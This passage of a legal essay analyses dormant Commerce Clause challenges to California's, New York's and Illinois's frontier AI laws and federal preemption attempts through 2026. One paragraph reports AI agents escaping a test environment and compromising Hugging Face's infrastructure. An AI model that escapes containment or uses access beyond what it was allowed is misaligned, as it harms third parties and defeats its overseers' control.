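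David Post objects in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that locating a user is easier than working out what the user's state, county and town require, and that better geolocation leaves a website with more requirements to work out. This is a serious worry for a small website facing thousands of local codes, but less so for a company that has more than $500 million in revenue and faces three frontier AI statutes.

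Company records could resolve much of the factual dispute. They would show which features a developer already varies by location, how many people get around its blocks, and what it changed after California's law took effect.

### What a training threshold regulates

A threshold of 10^26 operations only determines whether a developer must file reports with California or New York, so a developer in Texas may still train a model with as much computing power as it likes. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for the expert group that advised California, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" for deciding which models a policy should cover. States use similar filters in other laws, such as California's consumer privacy law, which identifies covered businesses partly by their annual revenue.

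California's pork law went much further by dictating how out-of-state farms housed their pigs, and it survived the challenge in *Ross*. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* replies that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork or pencils. That may be a good reason for Congress to act, but the Court in *Ross* did not make the outcome depend on how national an industry is.

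Challengers would do better to attack the duties that apply before a sale or without one. Suppose a company in Seattle sells one frontier model in California and keeps a more powerful one for its own researchers. SB 53 requires the company to report to California on the risks of using the second model, although no Californian can buy it. The company could also face a penalty if it breaks its published promises about that model. New York's scope clause would probably not cover the second model unless someone developed or used it in New York.

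California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California, so *Ross* does not settle this case. The Harvard essay is too favorable to the states when it says that existing state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state.

California could answer that a model stolen or out of control in Seattle may do damage in Los Angeles. Goldsmith and Volokh note that other parts of the Constitution also require a "significant contact" between a state and the out-of-state conduct it regulates. A company that sells AI in California has some contact with the state, but a laboratory with no customers, staff or computers there has almost none.

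If California brought an enforcement action under SB 53 over a model used only in Seattle, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating a seller or regulating research in Washington. The court could forbid that use of the law and leave the rest in force. California's attorney general could also narrow the dispute by announcing that the state will enforce SB 53 only where a model has some connection to California.

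### Costs, benefits and coverage

There are few hard figures on the cost of compliance, and lawyers on both sides mostly argue without them. Bullock infers that the burden is light from his claim that every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols SB 53 requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, similarly finds that the more ambitious bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

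The extra cost then lies mainly in filings, incident-reporting systems and legal review. Legal review could cost the most, because a careless sentence that would only embarrass a company in a voluntary document can lead to a $1 million penalty in a mandatory framework. Companies might therefore promise less in their frameworks.

A challenger can respond that a law requiring what companies already do has no benefit. The states' best answer is that a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. The laws also add duties that publishing a safety protocol does not fulfill, such as reporting incidents to the government.

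Events in 2026 strengthened the states' argument on this point. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, including a July breach in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said in August that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

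These failures make the danger less speculative than it was when Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in 2025, but they do not prove that the state laws would help. California's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not be reportable under it.

The claim that the laws crush startups is weak because of the size thresholds. A well-funded startup could cross the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold. It would then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a framework, and California could not seek civil penalties from it.

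Coverage is less certain for startups that modify other companies' models. California counts fine-tuning toward the compute total, so a startup that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model might wonder whether it had become a frontier developer. The attorney general could answer that with a short statement.

Weil and colleagues warned in April 2025 that fixed compute thresholds may become obsolete as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Developers could then train advanced models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the laws would cover less of the frontier than legislators intended.

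Narrower coverage reduces the burden, since developers owe fewer transparency reports, but it also reduces the benefit, possibly by more. A large company that has trained one model above the threshold must still maintain a framework and a reporting system, yet it could release a more capable model just below the threshold without a state-mandated report. Weil and colleagues therefore urged California to provide for regular updates. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

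A state may address part of a problem, so poor coverage does not by itself make a law unconstitutional. But poor coverage would give a challenger better evidence than the general complaint that paperwork does not prevent disasters. A court would need developers' own training figures to measure the gap in coverage.

To illustrate how Pike balancing might work, suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue, roughly the threshold for the heavier duties, spends $5 million a year on compliance, or 1 percent of its revenue. The producers in *Ross* alleged a cost increase of 9.2 percent.

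The AI figure is about nine times smaller than the pork figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the AI figure is a share of revenue and the pork figure was an increase in production costs. If the developer spends $2 billion a year, as a company losing money on AI might, the same $5 million is 0.25 percent of its costs. A farmer also needs more space for every additional sow, whereas a developer can use one framework for any number of customers. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $5 million would be 0.01 percent of revenue.

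The Court has never set a percentage at which a burden becomes substantial. In *Pike*, the packing plant would have cost about 29 percent of the value of the crop, but Arizona also had a weak reason for demanding it. The test concerns interstate commerce as a whole, so one company's accounts are only part of the evidence.

The benefit is much harder to estimate. Suppose five developers each spend the hypothetical $5 million, for a total of $25 million a year. To prevent $25 million in expected damage, the law would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 2.5 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.025 points. Nobody can measure such changes reliably, and California would have trouble claiming damage avoided in other states as a local benefit. But under *Pike*, the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive relative to the local benefits,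 so the state does not have to prove that the benefits match the costs. With numbers this uncertain, the challenger would probably fail.

Compliance may also get cheaper. In an article on automated compliance, LawAI cites the law professor Paul Ohm's prediction that AI will reduce the cost of compliance to nearly zero, because much of the work is compiling and summarizing information. LawAI is more cautious about the near future, and notes that companies would still lose what they could have done with the resources a rule diverts.

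### Several state laws at once

A developer that could bear the burden of California's law alone might still object to the combined burden of California's, New York's and Illinois's. In *Healy*, the beer-pricing case, the Court said judges should ask what would happen if many states adopted similar laws, which supports considering the three together. It is unclear how much weight that instruction still has after *Ross*.

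*Part I* of Bell's series describes two ways state rules can clash. In *Southern Pacific*, a railroad could satisfy every state by running trains short enough for the strictest one. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), no single type of mudguard could satisfy every state, because Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks and Arkansas required straight ones. A truck crossing both states had to change its mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

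Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that inconsistent rules are a separate ground for striking down a law after *Ross*. Volokh notes that national companies already comply with "scores of inconsistent regulations", and that in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Court rejected an argument about the burden of collecting sales tax for thousands of jurisdictions. However, Chief Justice Roberts and the justices who joined him in *Ross* did not accept that conflicting rules matter only in transportation cases. A developer that could prove a real conflict would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting a court to consider the argument.

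California's and New York's laws overlap heavily, but their main duties do not conflict:

| Duty | How the two laws compare | How a developer can satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report | Nearly identical wording | Publish one set of documents |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same 24-hour deadline | Send the information to both states |
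| Other critical safety incidents | New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days | Report to both by New York's deadline |
| Ownership disclosure and regulator's costs | New York only | File with New York and pay its charge |

The incident-reporting deadlines resemble the train-length limits in *Southern Pacific* because developers in effect have to meet the stricter state's deadline. But developers don't have to rebuild anything to operate across state lines, whereas railroads had to reconfigure their trains. Most of the remaining burden is duplicated compliance work.

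Illinois also requires an independent audit. Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The audit fills that gap at extra cost, but it does not require developers to do anything that the other two states forbid.

In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules "has not materialized", because most states were regulating particular uses of AI. It also thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development. Since then, three states have enacted frontier AI laws, but the states have largely copied one another.

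Rules about how AI products behave could cause more trouble. Frazier's essay in The Regulatory Review gives the example of states that differ on when and how AI agents must disclose what they are. An agent arranging a sale between people in two states might have to follow both sets of rules in one conversation. If one state required a disclosure that the other prohibited, the conflict would be much closer to the one over mudguards in *Bibb*.

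The frontier AI laws could also diverge. New York's new office can write rules, and it might require developers to publish security details that another state orders them to keep secret. A developer could then point to a direct conflict between the states' requirements. It cannot do that while its main complaint is having to send much the same information to several states.

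## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

A developer that would probably lose a *Pike* claim can still ask Congress for relief. Congress may displace a state law without showing that the law burdens commerce. The industry's allies first tried to preempt state AI laws through Congress in May 2025, before California or New York had enacted a frontier AI law.

### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans wrote the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The House passed the package by one vote. If the Senate had agreed, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035,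 and no federal duty would have replaced it.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes a moratorium of this kind from preemption, which it describes as replacing state statutes with federal ones. The two are constitutionally closer than this suggests, because a moratorium enacted by Congress also overrides state law, though only temporarily and without replacing it.

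The Senate took up the package under budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet access. According to Bullock, the final drafts put a state's broadband money at risk only if the state accepted a share of an extra $500 million, so a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the new money.

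The threat of losing broadband grants was weakest against California and New York, the states where it mattered most. Bullock quotes two conservative critics, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out that those two states could refuse the grants and keep enforcing their AI laws, while small rural states need the money.

Late in June, Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child online safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this condition would negate the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to The Washington Post, as cited in eWeek's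 *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the compromise had failed. Still, the proposal had divided Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did forty attorneys general from both parties. In November 2025, House Republican leaders, with Trump's public support, tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but they had given up by early December.

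Supporters of a single national rule have a better case than this record suggests. A developer would answer to one regulator, and voters in every state would have a say in the rules. Some Democrats agree, including Scott Peters of California, who backed a later federal bill because it offered uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

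Opponents answered that the moratorium offered no national rule. The Center for American Progress accepts preemption in some cases, but wants it to be narrow and paired with strong federal protections. It points to the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal baseline and lets states go further. Because California's and New York's laws are so alike, the patchwork argument is a better reason for Congress to legislate before the states diverge than to suspend the laws they have already passed.

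### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order in December 2025, days after the defense bill effort failed. It directs federal agencies to sue states, put financial pressure on them, and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws, but it does not itself preempt any state law.

A draft leaked in November had criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The signed order names only Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Bullock concluded that federal action against SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

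The Justice Department acted first. The attorney general's January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created a unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The memo lists three grounds for suing: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The department could already sue states, so the task force adds staff and priority but no new legal claim. Bullock expected it to find "slim pickings", noting that a company facing heavy costs from a plausibly preempted law could have sued on its own, and that he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws when the order came out.

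The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs and any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include SB 53 if the department read the First Amendment broadly. Being listed has no legal effect on a state law, but it exposes the state to the order's financial penalties.

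Those penalties start with BEAD money that states had planned to spend on purposes other than building networks, which Bullock puts at more than $21 billion. The legal objection is that Congress set a formula for distributing the money and never made it depend on AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against a similar condition, the Transportation Department's requirement that grant recipients help enforce immigration law. The court held that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

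States would have a harder time defending their broadband money. The BEAD statute exempts the program's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. It also requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could try to avoid that standard by arguing that the agency had no statutory power to withhold the money, and Bullock thinks they would have at least a decent chance.

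Every other agency must review its discretionary grants for the same purpose. These grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments. Whether an agency can legally use its grants this way will vary from grant to grant, because Congress gave some agencies much more freedom than others. A state might drop an AI bill rather than wait years to find out, though California and New York are among the least likely to.

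The part of the order most relevant to the frontier AI laws instructs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the FCC's main statute, the Communications Act, covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, calling this route "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

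There is little sign that the list, the grant conditions or the FCC standard has had much effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review from the end of November, names the order itself, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. It reports no published list, no grant withheld over an AI law and no FCC standard.

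On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on its proposed statement. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the order's theory, a state that makes a company change a model's accurate output to avoid unequal results between groups is forcing the company to deceive people. The proposed statement says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

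That wording leaves open whether there is a conflict. Before the proposal appeared, Bullock argued that Colorado's act prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and never required a false output. Even if a company adjusted an output, it could avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the adjustment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the commission that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts in any case, although a company could cite it in a lawsuit. The theory hardly applies to SB 53, which requires developers to publish and report information, not to change what a model tells its users.

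### *xAI v. Weiser*

By the time the FTC proposed its statement, Colorado had already replaced the act that the statement used as an example. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in April 2026, before the act was due to take effect on June 30. xAI mainly argued that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by controlling what the company's chatbot, Grok, could tell users. In a separate count, it alleged that Colorado was violating the dormant Commerce Clause by regulating AI development beyond the state's borders.

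The Commerce Clause count faced familiar difficulties. The act covered developers doing business in Colorado, so xAI could not easily argue that it targeted companies with no ties to the state, and after *Ross*, showing that the act affected xAI's work elsewhere would not have been enough. But the act also required developers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, which could affect how they built a system. This demands more than publishing a safety framework, so xAI might have had more evidence of a burden than a challenger to SB 53 would.

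The Justice Department intervened later that month, arguing that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause. The department objected that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination included unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It left the Commerce Clause argument to xAI, even though the memo creating the task force had listed that argument first.

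Colorado agreed to pause enforcement while the case was pending. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mainly requires giving people notice when AI affects decisions about them. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on any of the claims.

Supporters of the task force can reasonably count this as a practical success, since the act they opposed never took effect and the lawsuit gave legislators a reason to hurry. But Colorado was trying to change the act well before the task force existed. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature postponed its start date in 2025. Bullock notes that Polis disliked the act enough to support federal preemption of state AI laws. The lawsuit may have affected the new law's timing or terms, but Colorado would probably have weakened the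 old one anyway.

It was not a victory for the Commerce Clause argument. The department's equal protection claim also does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither has an exemption based on diversity. No one appears to have sued to block either law by early December 2026. xAI sued California in December 2025 on free speech and property rights grounds, but over a different statute, which requires developers to describe their training data.

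Large developers may see little to gain from suing over state AI laws. They already publish safety frameworks, and a lawsuit would require them to disclose evidence about their costs and internal practices. Congress could give them a national standard without that disclosure or the risk of losing in court.

### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

In legislative recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state powers. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes this as more nuanced than blanket preemption, but the difference matters little for frontier developers because the framework would stop states from regulating AI development. The technology industry and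 venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

A draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have displaced state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, but spared laws on their use and deployment. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also have imposed federal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said in a question-and-answer sheet that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. LawAI considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption too broad.

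Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Its federal duties go well beyond California's:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the heavier duties begin | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
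| Outside review | None required | Yearly compliance audit; continuing assessment for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Maximum penalty for ordinary violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Enforcement | California attorney general | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce secretary may suspend one that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

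Section 9(b) of the bill's text, released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. California would lose its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports, and incident reports, and probably for the summaries of internal risks that developers send to its emergency office. Illinois would lose its audit requirement. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside all three areas.

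The word "new" could let a state argue that the clause doesn't cover SB 53, because California enacted it before Congress acted, or that a duty copied from the federal act adds nothing new. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. A judge who focused on the statute's wording might still hesitate to apply the clause to those laws. The sponsors could prevent the dispute by deleting "new".

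Section 9(c) preserves four kinds of state authority:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for businesses and people who deploy or use AI, provided they impose no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release;
- laws protecting minors from harms caused by AI;
- rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

Even with these exceptions, section 9(b) may reach further than intended. The bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, with no minimum size, and the incident-reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If a state required the maker of a small diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, section 9(b) might displace that rule even though the federal reporting duty would not apply, because the model was far below 10^26 operations. The heading above the definition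 refers to "frontier AI", which would help the state argue for a narrower reading.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned of this kind of overreach into patient and consumer safety. It also objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market of private organizations meant to assess the largest developers would take years to set up. Preemption would have lasted three years under the June draft but has no end date under the July bill. Delaying the start of section 9(b) would answer ARI's objection about timing without giving up national uniformity.

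### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On November 19, Trahan published a new proposal. According to Broadband Breakfast, it calls for floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the bill.

This may protect SB 53 less than it seems to. If the new version keeps the July bill's duties, California's law is weaker on audits and penalties and provides no power to stop a dangerous model. The federal standard could displace California's law if the two are compared as a whole, though parts of it might survive a provision-by-provision comparison. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need a framework under California's law but would fall below the federal bill's spending threshold. Someone would have to decide whether covering more companies makes a law more protective.

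The Clean Air Act shows one way to write such a test. California may set its own standards for new cars if they are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", but it needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. Giving the Commerce Department a similar role in AI would let an administration hostile to state laws block them. Leaving the question to courts would avoid that but would mean years of litigation.

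The larger benefit of a floor is that California could strengthen its law, for example by adding an audit requirement or shortening a reporting deadline. Section 9(b) would bar both changes even if the federal standard proved inadequate. With a floor, however, developers would again have to follow the strictest state's rules.

Other members of Congress want the same thing as Trahan. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a rival frontier safety bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports it partly because it leaves her state room to set its own safeguards.

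Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the full House. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the prospects for a federal floor, a minimum standard that would leave stronger state laws in place. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. They will also need either the signature of Trump, who has spent more than a year trying to remove those state laws, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If Congress passes nothing before the new year, New York's act and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect on January 1.
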